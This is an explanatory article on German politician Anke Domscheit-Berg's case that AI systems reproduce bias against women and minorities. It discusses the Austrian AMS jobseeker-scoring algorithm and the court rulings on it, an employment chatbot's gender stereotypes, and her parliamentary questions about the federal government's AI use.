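# Anke Domscheit-Berg on algorithmic discrimination, gender and fairness in AI systems

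## Her feminist and digital politics, and her argument about biased algorithms

Anke Domscheit-Berg (born 1968) is a German digital-policy politician and feminist activist who sat in the Bundestag, the federal parliament, for The Left party from October 2017 to March 2025. She argues that AI and automated decision systems reproduce bias against women and minorities. An automated decision system is software that makes or prepares decisions about people, using fixed rules, statistics or machine learning. Bias here means a systematic skew in data or output that puts a group at a disadvantage.

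### Career and activism

Domscheit-Berg worked as a management consultant at Accenture and McKinsey. In 2007 she ran the McKinsey study *A Wake Up Call for Female Leadership in Europe*, which analysed the career opportunities of female managers. The study was for the Global Summit of Women in Berlin, a conference of 900 professionally successful women. She also worked on McKinsey's *Women Matter*, about how top female executives influence company success. From 2008 to 2011 she lobbied for Microsoft in Germany.

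She was a founding member of FidAR (*Frauen in die Aufsichtsräte*, "women onto supervisory boards"), which campaigns for a statutory quota. In a 2009 commentary for the Berlin daily *Die Tageszeitung*, she wrote that the financial crisis had given the call for more women in management "a new weight", and she demanded a quota for supervisory boards and a "gender equality law for the private sector".

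Her later campaigns had less to do with boardrooms. She played a leading part in #aufschrei ("outcry"), a debate about everyday sexism that began in Germany in January 2013. Between 2013 and 2017 she published two books, including *Ein bisschen gleich ist nicht genug!* (roughly "A bit equal is not enough!") in 2015. In 2017 she helped start the Goldener Zaunpfahl ("golden fence post"), a mock prize for absurd gendered marketing.

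Domscheit-Berg has also campaigned for open government. She co-founded the Government 2.0 network in Germany and initiated its first camp in 2009. She wants public authorities to put their data online in machine-readable form and without a licence, unless the data are personal or relevant to security. In 2010 she told the radio station Deutschlandfunk that she welcomed WikiLeaks' aim of transparent government, but she also appealed to the conscience of people who publish secret documents. She has called for the Federal Office for Information Security to be independent of the interior ministry, because she sees a possible conflict of interest between the office's work and that of the intelligence services.

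She belonged to the Greens and then, from 2012 to 2014, to the Pirate Party. She entered the Bundestag on The Left's list in 2017 but joined the party only in 2021. In parliament she led her group on the Digital Agenda committee and was a deputy member of the study commission on artificial intelligence. The Bundestag's *Protokoll der 17. Sitzung* (2022), the digital committee's minutes for its meeting on the EU AI Act on 26 September 2022, lists her among The Left's members, as does the *Protokoll der 38. Sitzung* (2023) for a public hearing on generative AI on 24 May 2023. These lists are evidence of her post but not of her views on either subject.

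### How software can discriminate

The examples here come from the researchers and organisations named with them, and nobody should read them as Domscheit-Berg's own.

The best-known cause of algorithmic discrimination is skewed past data. A machine-learning system finds patterns in old cases and applies them to new ones. AlgorithmWatch, a group that studies automated decisions, warns that if men have long held most of a company's senior posts, the software may adopt this inequality and classify women as less suitable. Amazon had this problem with an experimental recruiting tool. *Inside the black box*, a publication of the Friedrich-Ebert-Stiftung, a foundation close to Germany's Social Democrats, recounts that the tool began to penalise résumés containing the word "women" and that Amazon scrapped it. The case is good evidence that the mechanism is real but poor evidence of how common it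 is, since it concerns one tool at one company and the fault came to light during testing. *Inside the black box* nevertheless describes gender bias in recruitment platforms as a persistent problem in 2025, with systems that favour male-coded language or rank women lower for technical roles.

Data can also be skewed because some people are missing from them. Müller (2024) notes that developers train face recognition far more often on the faces of white men, and that the systems then recognise women and people of colour less well. She adds that the data are only one of many possible causes.

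Another cause is a bad choice of target, the thing the system has to predict. An employer wants good workers but has no data that directly records the quality of their work, so the developers use promotion instead. Suppose that 100 women and 100 men did equally good work, and that the firm promoted 15 of the women and 30 of the men. A model that predicts promotion correctly will on average give women half the score of men, and it will be accurate when checked against the firm's records. The error is in treating promotion as a measure of quality, and more data of the same kind will not remove it.

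Deleting the field for sex does not help much either, because other data fields can act as proxies, standing in for a protected trait as part-time work can for sex. If 50 of 100 female applicants and 10 of 100 male applicants have worked part-time, a filter that rejects everyone with part-time experience leaves 50 women and 90 men without using anyone's sex. Employment gaps work the same way. The FES publication describes recruitment systems that filter out candidates for gaps spent caring for relatives or children.

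Gender also influences who develops digital technology, how and under what conditions, according to TU Dresden's *Third Gender Equality Report of the German Federal Government* (2022), a short account of the report discussed below. Prietl (2024), in *Hat Künstliche Intelligenz ein Geschlecht?* ("Does artificial intelligence have a gender?"), gives an example where design matters more than old records. Airport body scanners repeatedly flag trans people as a security risk because their bodies fit neither the male nor the female body that the scanner uses as the norm. A more mixed team might well have spotted that sooner. But it would still work from the same promotion records as an all-male team, so hiring more women as developers would at best partly remedy the other faults.

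An algorithm can harm people without rejecting them, or even without their seeing the decision it made. Müller reports an experiment in which Facebook showed an advert for lorry drivers mostly to men and one for childcare workers mostly to women. A woman who never saw the lorry advert would not know she had anything to complain about.

The law distinguishes between direct and indirect discrimination. Direct discrimination is worse treatment because of a protected trait such as sex or ethnic origin. A program that subtracts points for being female would clearly qualify, and German law also includes worse treatment because of pregnancy. Indirect discrimination is a neutral-looking rule that disadvantages a protected group without sufficient justification. The part-time filter above may be an example, but the gap between 50 and 90 does not prove it, because the employer can still try to show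 that the rule serves a legitimate aim and that the means are appropriate and necessary. That would be hard to show for most desk jobs. Requiring a particular qualification may be justified even if fewer women hold it.

Software has no legal duties, so the employer or authority that uses it has to answer for the result. The phrase "algorithm-mediated discrimination" fits this better than talk of a sexist algorithm. Kalogeropoulos, Lammers and colleagues use the phrase as their title in *Wegweiser Digitale Debatten*, a guide for the federal family ministry.

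### The steps of her argument

Domscheit-Berg's general claim depends on several premises, and her record supports some much better than others. The order and wording of the steps here are a reconstruction.

Her argument begins with the inequality in society that algorithms reproduce. This is the part she has argued for longest. The 2007 study dealt with women's careers, she demanded a law in the 2009 commentary, and the 2015 book carries the subtitle that we are "still a long way from gender equality". These campaigns were about women, but her claim about algorithms extends to minorities. Findings on female managers cannot support the claim about minorities, which needs separate evidence of the sort Müller gives for face recognition.

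The next step in her argument is the technical claim that software built on the records of an unequal society will carry the inequality forward. Evidence about sexism can't establish this, because it depends on the target, the data fields and whether anybody tested the results, and developers can get all of these right. The claim that AI can reproduce bias is therefore well supported, but it is too strong to say that every system does, so each one has to be examined. One of her own examples is the AMS algorithm, a statistical model from Austria's public employment service for sorting jobseekers by their predicted chance of finding work.

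The question now extends to generative AI. Carlota Memba Aguado, a doctoral researcher in law in Amsterdam, points to studies in which it reproduces discriminatory stereotypes. A stereotype in a chatbot's answer is not itself a decision about anyone, but it may influence one when a personnel department asks the chatbot to rank applicants. The same questions about target and proxies then apply.

A defender of automation could fairly reply that the biased records came from human decisions, so a program that merely copies those decisions leaves women no worse off than before. A program is also easier to test than a manager, because one can feed it a thousand CVs, change only the sex and compare the scores. This seems right to me as far as it goes, but it only supports using software that someone actually tests. An untested program can apply one manager's prejudice to every applicant in a country,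 and applicants may assume the result is objective.

A rejected applicant cannot find a fault in a system's target or proxy from the rejection letter, so someone has to examine the system itself. Domscheit-Berg's open-government work also favours such scrutiny, and in the Bundestag she put written questions to the government about its own AI. Her demand for open data reasonably excludes personal data, but a check for discrimination usually needs individual results together with sex or origin. An audit is therefore a better fit than publication alone, because someone other than the team that built the system can check its data, workings and results with confidential access to the records. Domscheit-Berg takes a similar position on the Federal Office for Information Security, where she wants distance between the people who check and a ministry with its own interests, though her view on that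 office does not prove her view on AI audits.

### The Third Gender Equality Report

The German government had meanwhile commissioned its own experts on much the same question, how to shape digitalisation fairly for both sexes. It sent its Third Gender Equality Report to the Bundestag in June 2021, with a statement that took up selected recommendations (Bundesregierung, 2021). The economist Aysel Yollu-Tok chaired the expert commission. The federal family ministry (BMBFSFJ) also lists among its members Stefan Ullrich, a computer scientist and philosopher, and Timm Teubner, a professor of trust in digital services.

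The commission rejected the hope that technical progress would improve equality by itself, for example through working from home or more efficient use of time. It found that digital applications were already worsening structural barriers, gender stereotypes and discrimination. TU Dresden also lists algorithms' new potential for discrimination as one of the report's themes. Domscheit-Berg shares this diagnosis, and the commission's finding gives her view some support because it does not depend on her politics.

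On 7 April 2022, the day the Bundestag debated the report, the Deutscher Frauenrat, Germany's main association of women's organisations, urged the government to act on the report's digital-policy recommendations. *Bundesregierung muss digitalpolitische Empfehlungen aus dem 3. Gleichstellungsbericht als Handlungsgrundlage nutzen* (2022) called for coordination across ministries, led by the digital ministry, and for equality as a guiding principle of the national digital strategy. Such coordination could get more officials in Berlin working on the subject. Domscheit-Berg's interest in openness goes further than the association's demand, because coordination would not by itself let an outsider inspect a hiring program.

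She did not speak in that debate. The Bundestag's *Stenografischer Bericht, 28. Sitzung* (2022) lists fourteen speakers on the report, and The Left's was Heidi Reichinnek.

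## The Austrian job-centre algorithm

The AMS algorithm, named after the Austrian employment service (Arbeitsmarktservice), was officially called the Arbeitsmarktchancen-Assistenzsystem (AMAS). It became a leading case in the German-language debate on algorithmic discrimination, in which Domscheit-Berg took part. The criticism discussed here comes from lawyers, social scientists and journalists, not from her.

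The criticism reached German readers early. In *Können Algorithmen diskriminieren?* ("Can algorithms discriminate?"), Fröhlich and Spiecker genannt Döhmann (2018) objected that the model lowered every woman's score, and lowered it further for women with children to look after, but not for men with children. Gress (2020), in *Digitalisiertes Patriarchat* ("Digitalised patriarchy"), presented Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, as more or less a living counterexample to the system. This argument is weak because one successful woman does not refute a model of averages, and the formula itself is better evidence.

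### How the model worked

The AMS began the project in 2016, when Austrian unemployment stood at 9.1%, up from 5.9% in 2008. *Arbeitsmarktchancen Assistenz-System* (Marte-Huainigg, 2020), which presents the model for the AMS, opens with these unemployment figures. Holl, Kernbeiß and Wagner-Pinter (2018) published the method in *Das AMS-Arbeitsmarktchancen-Modell* for Synthesis, the research firm that developed it.

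The model used sex, age group, citizenship (Austrian, other EU or non-EU), education, health impairment, care duties, occupation and the local labour market. Most of these inputs were coarse, with three levels for education and only two for occupation (production and services). It also used the person's record over the previous four years: how much of that time they had spent in insured, unsubsidised work, how often and how long they had been registered with the AMS, and which AMS programmes they had attended.

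The model used these data to predict a jobseeker's chance of at least 90 days of unsubsidised work within seven months (short-term) and of at least 180 days of work within two years (long-term). Jobseekers with a short-term chance above 66% went into the high group (A), those with a long-term chance below 25% went into the low group (C), and everybody else went into the middle group (B). The developers estimated separate versions for people who had already been out of work for some time, at quarterly intervals up to two years and then at 30, 36 and 48 months. They also built versions for young people, recent migrants and people with patchy records, such as parents returning to work, but described the estimates for these groups as only partially valid.

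The AMS planned to concentrate support on the middle group, where it expected support to be most effective. People in the high group were to get quick job placement, since they would probably find work anyway. PPC Land's *Austrian court rules employment algorithm complies with GDPR Article 22*, a trade-press account of a later judgment, reports that the low group kept access to 90–95% of support measures but not to expensive specialist training. Contrary to some summaries of the case, the low group would therefore not have lost all support. But specialist training is the sort of help that could change a person's prospects most.

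### A worked example

The model is a logistic regression, a standard method for predicting a yes-or-no outcome. It adds up a number for each characteristic, and the total, x, can be any positive or negative number. A formula then turns x into a probability p between 0 and 1:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

Here e is the constant 2.718. If x is 0, p is exactly 50%. Positive totals give more than 50% and negative totals less.

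Holl and colleagues publish the numbers used in the short-term prediction at the start of unemployment. The starting value of 0.10 applies to a reference man: an Austrian under 30 with no more than compulsory schooling, a background in services, good health, no care duties, a favourable local labour market, steady work over the past four years and no earlier spell with the AMS. His predicted chance is 1 / (1 + e^(−0.10)), or 52%.

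For an otherwise identical woman, the model subtracts 0.14, which brings her total to −0.04 and her chance to 49%. If she has care duties, it subtracts another 0.15, which lowers her total to −0.19 and her chance to 45%. The developers applied the care field only to women, so a father who looks after his children alone keeps his 52%. Their count of possible jobseeker types confirms this. They count 81,000, which is the right figure if men have no care field, whereas multiplying out all the categories gives 108,000. They do not explain the choice, but perhaps care duties lowered employment in the records only for women.

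All three people are below the upper threshold of 66%, so the subtraction does not put them on different sides of it. It can do so for other people, and the table applies the same formula to two other work records.

| Work record | Man | Woman | Woman with care duties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steady work, no earlier AMS spell | 52% | 49% | 45% |
| Steady work, one short earlier AMS spell | 68% | 65% | 61% |
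| In work less than 75% of the time, no earlier AMS spell | 35% | 31% | 28% |

With one short earlier spell, the man is in the high group and the woman is not. (The earlier spell raises the score, which looks odd. Seasonal workers, who lose and find jobs routinely, may be the reason.)

The last row matters more for the debate about women than the deduction for sex. The deduction for time out of steady work is 0.74, about five times the deduction for being female, and parents who stop work to raise children are likely to lose points this way. Removing sex from the model would still have left much of the disadvantage in place, because the work record acts as a proxy. The deductions for being 50 or older (0.70) and for a health impairment (0.67) are of similar size. The deduction for citizenship from outside the EU is only 0.05, but this calculation excludes the recent migrants who have their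 own version of the model.

### The AMS's defence

The AMS did not deny that women got lower scores. It argued that the model described inequality in the labour market but did not cause it. If employers hire fewer women, it reasoned, an accurate forecast has to be lower for women, and deleting the number would only hide the problem. The AMS also expected women to gain support overall, because lower scores would move many of them from the high group to the middle one, where the money was to go. It added that the score was only a starting point and that caseworkers could overrule it.

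The first answer is right about the coefficients, which the developers estimated from real cases begun in 2015 and 2016. It is less convincing about the system as a whole, because the thresholds of 66% and 25% and the exclusion of fathers' care duties were design choices, not facts about the labour market. A forecast also doesn't imply that the people with the worst prospects should lose access to the most expensive training. In the main critical study, *Algorithmic Profiling of Job Seekers in Austria*, Allhutter, Cech and colleagues (2020) treat the system as a means of making counselling more efficient and labour-market programmes more effective. With their subtitle, *How Austerity Politics Are Made Effective*, they rightly emphasise the spending decision attached to the forecast. Once that decision follows from the score, the model helps to determine people's chances as well as describe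 them.

The claim that women would gain has better support than critics usually acknowledge. Among people with full records at the start of unemployment, Holl and colleagues put 39% of men's cases and 21% of women's in the high group, and 3% of men's and 5% of women's in the low group. That leaves 58% of men's cases and 74% of women's in the middle group, so on these figures women as a whole would have been more likely to qualify for the best support.

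But an average gain does not help the women who fall into the low group. That group grows quickly with time out of work, from 4% of cases at the start to 45% after twelve months and 65% after two years. The developers give no breakdown by sex for the later dates, so it is unclear from their figures whether women who had been out of work for a year would have gained or lost. Among people with a migration background, 31% of cases were in the low group after six months.

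According to PPC Land, caseworkers had to interview each person before settling on a group and could correct the algorithm's result, at least on paper. They were also trained to look for things the model left out, such as motivation, debts and housing problems, and AMS guidance prepared them for clients who asked to have their computed chances deleted. But a caseworker can correct only the errors she can see. She may notice a qualification that the three education levels miss, but she cannot tell whether a particular woman will meet the hiring obstacles behind the 0.14, and she has little reason to add it back. A 120-page report by Allhutter's team, listed by the Austrian Academy of Sciences (ÖAW), found far-reaching consequences for AMS staff as well as for jobseekers, which fits badly with the idea that the score was only a second opinion.

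### Accurate prediction and fair treatment

Allhutter et al. (2021), in *Ein Algorithmus für Arbeitslosigkeit* ("An algorithm for unemployment"), warned that error-prone systems were spreading in Europe's welfare states. According to published figures for the AMS algorithm, 85% of forecasts in the low group and 80% in the high group proved correct at the start of unemployment. The rates were almost identical for women and men, at 84% and 85% in the low group and 80% for both in the high group.

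Even with equal accuracy within each group, women and men faced different risks of error. Five per cent of women's cases were in the low group and 16% of those forecasts were wrong, so about 0.8% of all women's cases were there by mistake. The same calculation for men, 15% of 3%, gives about 0.45%. A woman was therefore nearly twice as likely as a man to be put in the low group and yet find work, though this is a rough estimate because the percentages are rounded. About 8% of all men's cases and 4% of women's were in the high group by mistake, so more men would have got light support when they needed more. This second error was much more common, with about 28,000 cases against 2,600 in the low group.

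Even a model without errors could lead to unfair treatment, depending on how the employment service responds to its forecasts. Suppose employers in some town turn down women for no good reason. A forecast that women there will find fewer jobs would then be correct. The service could respond with extra training or pressure on the employers, which would help to repair the injustice. But if it withheld training because of that forecast, the same prejudice would harm the women a second time.

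For the same reason, a lower score helps some women and hurts others. A woman just under 66% gets more help than a similar man just over it. At the lower threshold, the reverse happens. The developers did not print the long-term coefficients, but if the deduction for women were again 0.14, a man with a 26% chance would stay in the middle group, while a woman with the same record would have 23% and fall into the low one. The deduction looks like direct discrimination because it depends openly on sex, but whether it leads to worse treatment for a woman depends on which threshold she is near.

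A person's chance of finding work is also different from the benefit of helping them. Suppose a course would raise one jobseeker's chance from 20% to 35% and another's from 50% to 55%. Even with a perfect forecast of their chances without the course, the AMS plan would give it to the second jobseeker, although the first would gain three times as much. To spend the budget well, the AMS needed to predict the effect of the course, which its model did not do.

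The defence of the plan therefore depended on evidence that support worked better for the middle group than for the low one. *Algorithmic Profiling*, an evaluation from the economic research institute WIFO in Vienna, tested this and found no systematic evidence for it. Moving resources from the low group to the middle did not bring the expected efficiency gains, and the evaluation recommends giving priority to the most disadvantaged jobseekers. This is the most damaging finding about the AMS algorithm, and it does not depend on any view about gender. An unequal rule might be defensible if it put many more people into work, but under this one the low group would have lost its specialist training with no visible benefit.

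In its leaflet *AMAS Arbeitsmarktchancen-Assistenzsystem* (2019), the Austrian social ministry (BMASGK) did promise that a recognised research institute would observe the system's introduction and report regularly, so that problems could be fixed quickly. Such an evaluation needs to cover the spending rule as well as the forecasts, because a check of the hit rates alone would have found little wrong.

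### The court cases

A pilot had been running since the end of 2018, and caseworkers throughout Austria were to use the model from 1 January 2021. On 16 August 2020, the data protection authority banned the AMS from processing data with the model from the planned start date unless a suitable legal basis existed by then. *Ro 2021/04/0010-11* (2023), a judgment of Austria's highest administrative court, the Verwaltungsgerichtshof, recounts the authority's two main reasons. The authority held that the law on the AMS did not expressly allow this kind of profiling, and that the model amounted to an automated decision under Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data protection law. That article gives people a right not to be subject to decisions based solely on automated processing if the decisions have legal or similarly serious effects on them. The authority accepted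 that AMS guidelines left the final decision to caseworkers, but it thought the guidelines too weak to guarantee this.

The AMS appealed, and on 18 December 2020 the Federal Administrative Court, the court below the Verwaltungsgerichtshof, annulled the ban. It held that existing law allowed the AMS to use these data to assess people's chances, and that the system was not fully automated, because a human adviser had to discuss its results and decide on them.

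Three years later the Verwaltungsgerichtshof overturned that ruling. It had waited for the European Court of Justice to rule on SCHUFA, a German credit-rating company. On 7 December 2023 the European court decided that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if the score is decisive in what a bank does. On 21 December the Verwaltungsgerichtshof applied the same reasoning to the AMS. It agreed with the lower court that the law sufficiently covered the use of the data. But it found that giving the caseworker the final say formally did not settle the Article 22 question, because the score might still be decisive in practice. The lower court had not established what other factors counted and how much, so the Verwaltungsgerichtshof sent the case back. If the score proved decisive, the AMS would need specific legal permission, and the Verwaltungsgerichtshof saw none in the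 statute on the AMS.

On 1 September 2025 the Federal Administrative Court again ruled in favour of the AMS. According to PPC Land, it found that caseworkers had a substantive role. They could see an explanation of each classification and ask for a plausibility check, and the software could not overwrite their corrections. Offices also monitored whether caseworkers were just accepting the scores. The court saw no indication that staff would treat the score as decisive anyway. As reported, this reasoning relies heavily on instructions, training and controls. A count of how often caseworkers in the pilot changed a score would be stronger evidence, since people under time pressure may follow a number even when they are free to override it.

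By then the AMS had already deleted everything connected with the model. It did so in autumn 2020 because the ban also covered storing the data, and it put the loss at about 2.5 million euros. VOL.AT's *Court Sides with AMS on Algorithm* quotes the head of the AMS, Johannes Kopf, who felt vindicated but ruled out a revival because too much time had passed and one would probably use AI instead of regression today. Eurofound's *Austrian Court (BVwG) rules Public Employment Service (AMS) Algorithm Complies with GDPR* (2025) notes that the court did not allow an ordinary appeal, though the authority could still try an extraordinary one. In 2026, the AMS therefore has a ruling in its favour but has decided not to bring the model back.

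The AMS cannot fairly cite the ruling as proof that the model treated women equally, because the case was about data protection and the role of caseworkers. The judges did not have to decide whether subtracting 0.14 for being a woman was discrimination, whether a father's care duties should have counted, or whether the spending plan would work.

### The career chatbot

In January 2024, the AMS faced a similar complaint about its Berufsinfomat, a chatbot based on ChatGPT that answers questions about careers and training. The AMS developed it with the company Goodguys. Thomas Mader, who heads the AMS's careers information and research unit, called it a powerful answer to the challenges of AI in *Mit unserem KI-Tool AMS-Berufsinfomat haben wir im AMS also eine schlagkräftige Antwort*. Users soon complained that it recommended science programmes to men and humanities to women, according to the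 OECD's *Austrian Employment Chatbot Reproduces Gender Bias* (2024), an AI-generated entry in the organisation's incident monitor. The complaints prompted efforts to correct it. Prietl also uses the chatbot as an example of gender stereotypes in generative AI.

The evidence about the chatbot is thinner than for the AMS algorithm, because complaints show that it gave such answers but not how often. A user can also ignore career advice more easily than a jobseeker can ignore the group that determines her access to training. But the chatbot's fault is harder to find and remove. Anyone who could read the developers' paper could see the 0.14 and argue about it. The chatbot has no equivalent figure, so a tester has to ask it the same questions many times as a man and as a woman, and repeat the test whenever the underlying model changes.

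## Her questions about the German government's own AI

Domscheit-Berg first had to find out which AI systems Germany's federal ministries and agencies had. She did this mainly through minor interpellations (Kleine Anfragen), sets of written questions from members of the Bundestag that the government must answer in writing.

Section 104 of the Bundestag's rules of procedure lets members demand information on "specifically designated areas". The liberal FDP-Fraktion, in *Einsatz von Künstlicher Intelligenz bei der Beantwortung von Kleinen Anfragen* (2021), called the right to ask written questions a central instrument of the opposition. An opposition party can rarely pass a motion, but it doesn't need a majority to ask questions. The Bundestag publishes the questions and answers, and a government's admission about itself carries extra weight. But members can't interrupt an evasive answer, so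 they have to submit new questions and wait again, which is how one enquiry about AI became a series.

### The series and its figures

Domscheit-Berg is the first signatory of four sets of questions about AI in the federal administration, which suggests that she led them. The other signatories belonged to The Left too. The papers therefore contain positions she put her name to, though not necessarily her own wording.

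| Government's answer | Bundestag paper | AI applications |
|---|---|---|
| January 2022 | 20/430 | over 80 |
| August 2022 | 20/3020 (follow-up) | no new total |
| May 2023, with a supplement in September | 20/6862 and 20/8495 | over 100 |
| July 2024 | 20/12191 | over 200 |

The Left based its totals on the government's lists. The federal government (Bundesregierung, 2023) sent paper 20/8495 as a supplement, so the paper does not count as a separate interpellation. The 2024 questions also cite papers 20/9419 and 20/9685, but only by number, which does not establish that Domscheit-Berg led them.

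The Left described all these applications as "in use", but some were not. The first list included baggage-scanning software that nobody had yet certified or used, and an image search for customs officers that never got beyond a test. The 2024 list has several feasibility studies and a language model that the environment ministry only planned to introduce. The government also left out AI components in products such as firewalls. The rise from 80 to 200 is good evidence that AI was spreading through the administration, but it shows little about the risk to citizens, because a groundwater forecast and a program for asylum files each count as one application.

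### What the government admitted

The first set of questions began with a short version of her general argument. The signatories wrote that people often wrongly assume technical solutions are neutral, although social prejudices often shape the data. Almost the same sentences appear in the 2023 and 2024 sets.

Her most productive question was whether authorities had used a risk-class model to decide for or against a self-learning system. Such a model sorts systems by the harm they could do, so software for asylum cases needs much more checking than software for identifying types of wood. In January 2022 the German government replied that authorities had not used one in the great majority of cases.

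The government listed eight exceptions, but some of them classified health hazards rather than the risks of AI. The Robert Koch Institute, the federal public health agency, had offered two medical categories, "newly infected" and infected more than six months ago. The radiation protection office had supplied its classification of people's exposure to indoor concentrations. Only one of the eight entries explicitly followed the draft EU AI Act, and the government kept the details of two others secret.

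In their follow-up, *Künstliche Intelligenz im Geschäftsbereich der Bundesregierung*, Domscheit-Berg, Sitte and colleagues (2022) asked why the government's officials evidently did not know what a risk-class model was. The Bundesregierung (2022) replied that it did know. It explained that authorities were still testing what AI could do, that most of the systems were not fully automated, and that a single model did not seem suitable for such varied uses. The last reason is weak, since risk classes are meant to treat different uses differently. The first is reasonable for a laboratory prototype but less so for the six chatbots already answering the public's questions about topics such as vehicle tax, Brexit and giving up smoking. The government conceded that nobody had evaluated these chatbots yet and promised an evaluation at the end of the pilot.

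Domscheit-Berg was a deputy member of the Bundestag's study commission on AI, which sat from 2018 to 2020 and made many recommendations for the public sector. According to her questions, the commission wanted authorities to develop and apply a risk-class model or a similar rating of how critical a system is. The Data Ethics Commission and the expert platform Lernende Systeme ("learning systems") had given similar advice. She and her colleagues complained that the government had left the study commission's public-sector recommendations out of its updated AI strategy in December 2020, and they later asked why authorities had ignored the advice on risk.

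The government answered that authorities did take the recommendations into account when they assessed, used and tested AI. It gave no example. This is hard to reconcile with its earlier admission, unless officials had considered the advice and usually decided against it. (Her seat on the commission does not by itself show which of the recommendations she had supported.)

Two years later, her group asked when a risk-class model would be ready and whether authorities would have to apply it before introducing a new system. The Bundesregierung (2024) gave no date and made no commitment. It was still examining how the AI Act's risk classes would affect the administration.

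These answers show that a check recommended by the Bundestag's own experts was mostly missing in 2022, and that the government still had no common model to announce in 2024. They do not show that any federal system discriminated against anyone, partly because only one question in the four sets dealt directly with bias. It concerned software that the Federal Office for Migration and Refugees used to search records of asylum interviews for security-relevant information. Domscheit-Berg and her colleagues asked whether anyone had evaluated the software for bias and misinterpretation, and how often its alerts had led the office to pass information to the police or intelligence services. The case was well chosen because a false alert could seriously harm an asylum seeker.

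In 2023 Domscheit-Berg, Sitte and colleagues went further in *Einsatz Künstlicher Intelligenz im Geschäftsbereich der Bundesregierung*, writing of a growing impression that the government used AI without systematic risk assessment, protection against discrimination or evaluation. The government's own admission supported the complaint about risk assessment. The complaint about discrimination was an inference, since an authority can test for bias without a risk-class model. Even if an authority ran no such test, that would not show whether its system was biased.

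### A register, risk assessment and audits

In these papers, she states some of her demands for the administration as opinions and puts others as questions that make her preferred answer fairly clear. In 2024 she and her colleagues praised the Netherlands for its national AI register, in operation since 2022, and asked whether Germany planned one. The government pointed to a "marketplace of AI possibilities", which was meant to help authorities find and reuse one another's applications, and said it was considering a transparency register as part of that project.

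A marketplace for officials serves a different purpose from a public register. Officials looking for software want to know what it can do, while someone whose application was rejected wants to know whether software played a part, what data it used and who checked it.

A register could not list every piece of AI, now that it is built into firewalls and word processors, but it could be limited to systems that make or prepare decisions about people. The extra work should be modest, because authorities already compile much of this information each time The Left asks for it.

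Another objection to the demand for risk assessment before use is that most of these applications are harmless. The lists largely support this. The Bundesregierung marked ten of the first 48 entries in the 2023 list as fully automated. Seven of them concern engineering, materials research or earthquakes. The other three are a tax-office chatbot with preset answers, a program that sorts IT security news and a calculation of how long a patient has had HIV. None of the ten grants or refuses anyone anything, so a long assessment of each would waste officials' time. But a quick initial screening would be enough to set such systems aside.

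Two of the entries not marked as fully automated deserve a closer look. To help the states' tax authorities find online traders, the Federal Central Tax Office uses Xpider to estimate whether a website belongs to a business. A program at the Federal Office for Economic Affairs and Export Control recommends that staff re-examine an applicant's documents. A human makes the decision in both cases. That was also true of the AMS algorithm, and the Austrian courts still had to ask how much its score influenced the caseworker. Neither German entry is evidence of bias, but a biased selection of people for extra checks could put a group at a disadvantage even if every later decision were correct.

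Domscheit-Berg and her colleagues raised independent audits most clearly in the 2022 follow-up, in a passage about bots that help citizens fill in official forms and might affect their legal claims. They asked whether civil-society organisations would get access to the algorithms and be able to check independently that citizens' interests were protected. The government replied that no such bots were in use and that its bots made no decisions. It did have one that helped people apply for a tax identification number. In 2023 and 2024 her group also asked who had carried out each evaluation and whether the full results were public.

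Security is the strongest objection to openness. The government refused to give details about the intelligence services' AI, even in classified form. It argued that opponents who knew the data sources could tamper with the data, and that outside evaluators could become targets for spies. These are good reasons not to publish the details, but weaker reasons to avoid an audit, which a body with security clearance could carry out in confidence.

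In 2022 the government was considering such a body, an office for assessing the algorithms of security authorities (known as ABOS). Domscheit-Berg had also asked a written question in her own name related to these plans. In July 2024 the office was still unfinished. When her group asked how often the government had briefed parliamentary committees on the security authorities' AI, the government gave no number and said only that it reported continuously and when there was reason to. The whole first answer, including its ordinary entries, was initially classified as restricted, and the public got a version with blacked-out lines only after a request for its release.

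### The Left's work after she left parliament

The papers from after March 2025 are her party's work and not evidence of her own views. Lemke, Bünger and colleagues (2025) continued the series in October with *Einsatz Künstlicher Intelligenz im Geschäftsbereich der Bundesregierung*. They filled a gap in the earlier questions by asking directly how authorities had examined the risk that each application might contribute to discrimination against groups such as women, Black people, disabled people or the poor, and what the authorities were doing to reduce it. In their preamble, they also made the broader claim that AI systems systematically disadvantage these groups. Domscheit-Berg and her colleagues had written more cautiously, in the papers she led, that prejudice often shapes the data.

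The Bundesregierung (2025) answered on 21 November. According to heise online's *Invisible Revolution*, it no longer gave a total because AI had become part of ordinary office software, so there is no later official count to compare with the 200 of 2024. The marketplace, now called MaKI, had meanwhile become the central transparency register, and states and municipalities had been able to use it since November 2024. Lemke and her colleagues described the register as voluntary and asked for a complete, compulsory one. A voluntary register is better than none, but it lets authorities opt out, including those with the most to hide.

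In March 2026, the party followed its questions with demands. In *Gesellschaftliche Risiken von KI-Anwendungen ernst nehmen* ("Taking the social risks of AI applications seriously"), Lemke, Bünger and colleagues (2026) called for a risk assessment of every AI application in the federal administration and a public register that includes the results. They accused the government of leaving some applications unrated and rating all the others, including chatbots, as low or minimal risk, even where the AI Act required a higher class. If they are right, the government misapplied the rules, but a wrong risk class is not evidence that an application discriminates.

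The motion's example of actual harm is the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which the tax authority wrongly demanded money back from thousands of families. Lemke and colleagues mention it in half a sentence, with a link to Wikipedia, and write that the unlawful claims hit people whose names did not look Dutch. A name can be a proxy for ethnic origin, so the case is directly relevant to discrimination against minorities. It is a strong argument for checking benefit systems before anyone relies on them, but it doesn't show whether a German federal system has the same fault, and Lemke and colleagues name no German victim.

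The motion also demanded that the administration use no AI that carried a danger of racist, sexist or ableist discrimination, which would be difficult to carry out. The signatories themselves wrote that bias in the training data of language models can hardly be ruled out. Taken literally, the demand would therefore exclude almost every language model, including the translation and transcription tools they were prepared to accept. A rule based on the particular use and its measured errors would be easier to apply.

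On 10 June 2026 the Bundestag's digital committee recommended rejecting the motion. The CDU/CSU, SPD and AfD voted against it, and the Greens and The Left voted for it. *Gesellschaftliche Risiken von KI-Anwendungen ernst nehmen* (Deutscher Bundestag, 2026), the committee's report, records their reasons. The CDU/CSU praised the government's work in Brussels on changing the AI rules, the AfD feared harm to competition and innovation, and the SPD thought a government bill already met the motion's main aims. None of their recorded reasons contradicts the finding about missing or mistaken risk ratings. The Greens found the motion very focused on risks but agreed that the state should set an example with transparent applications and clear risk assessments.

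Two months after the AfD voted against the motion, the German government answered the party's own questions on the subject in *Kriterien und Grenzen für den Einsatz Künstlicher Intelligenz bei Verwaltungsentscheidungen des Bundes* (2026), which covers the criteria and limits for using AI in federal administrative decisions.

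## The EU AI Act and German anti-discrimination law

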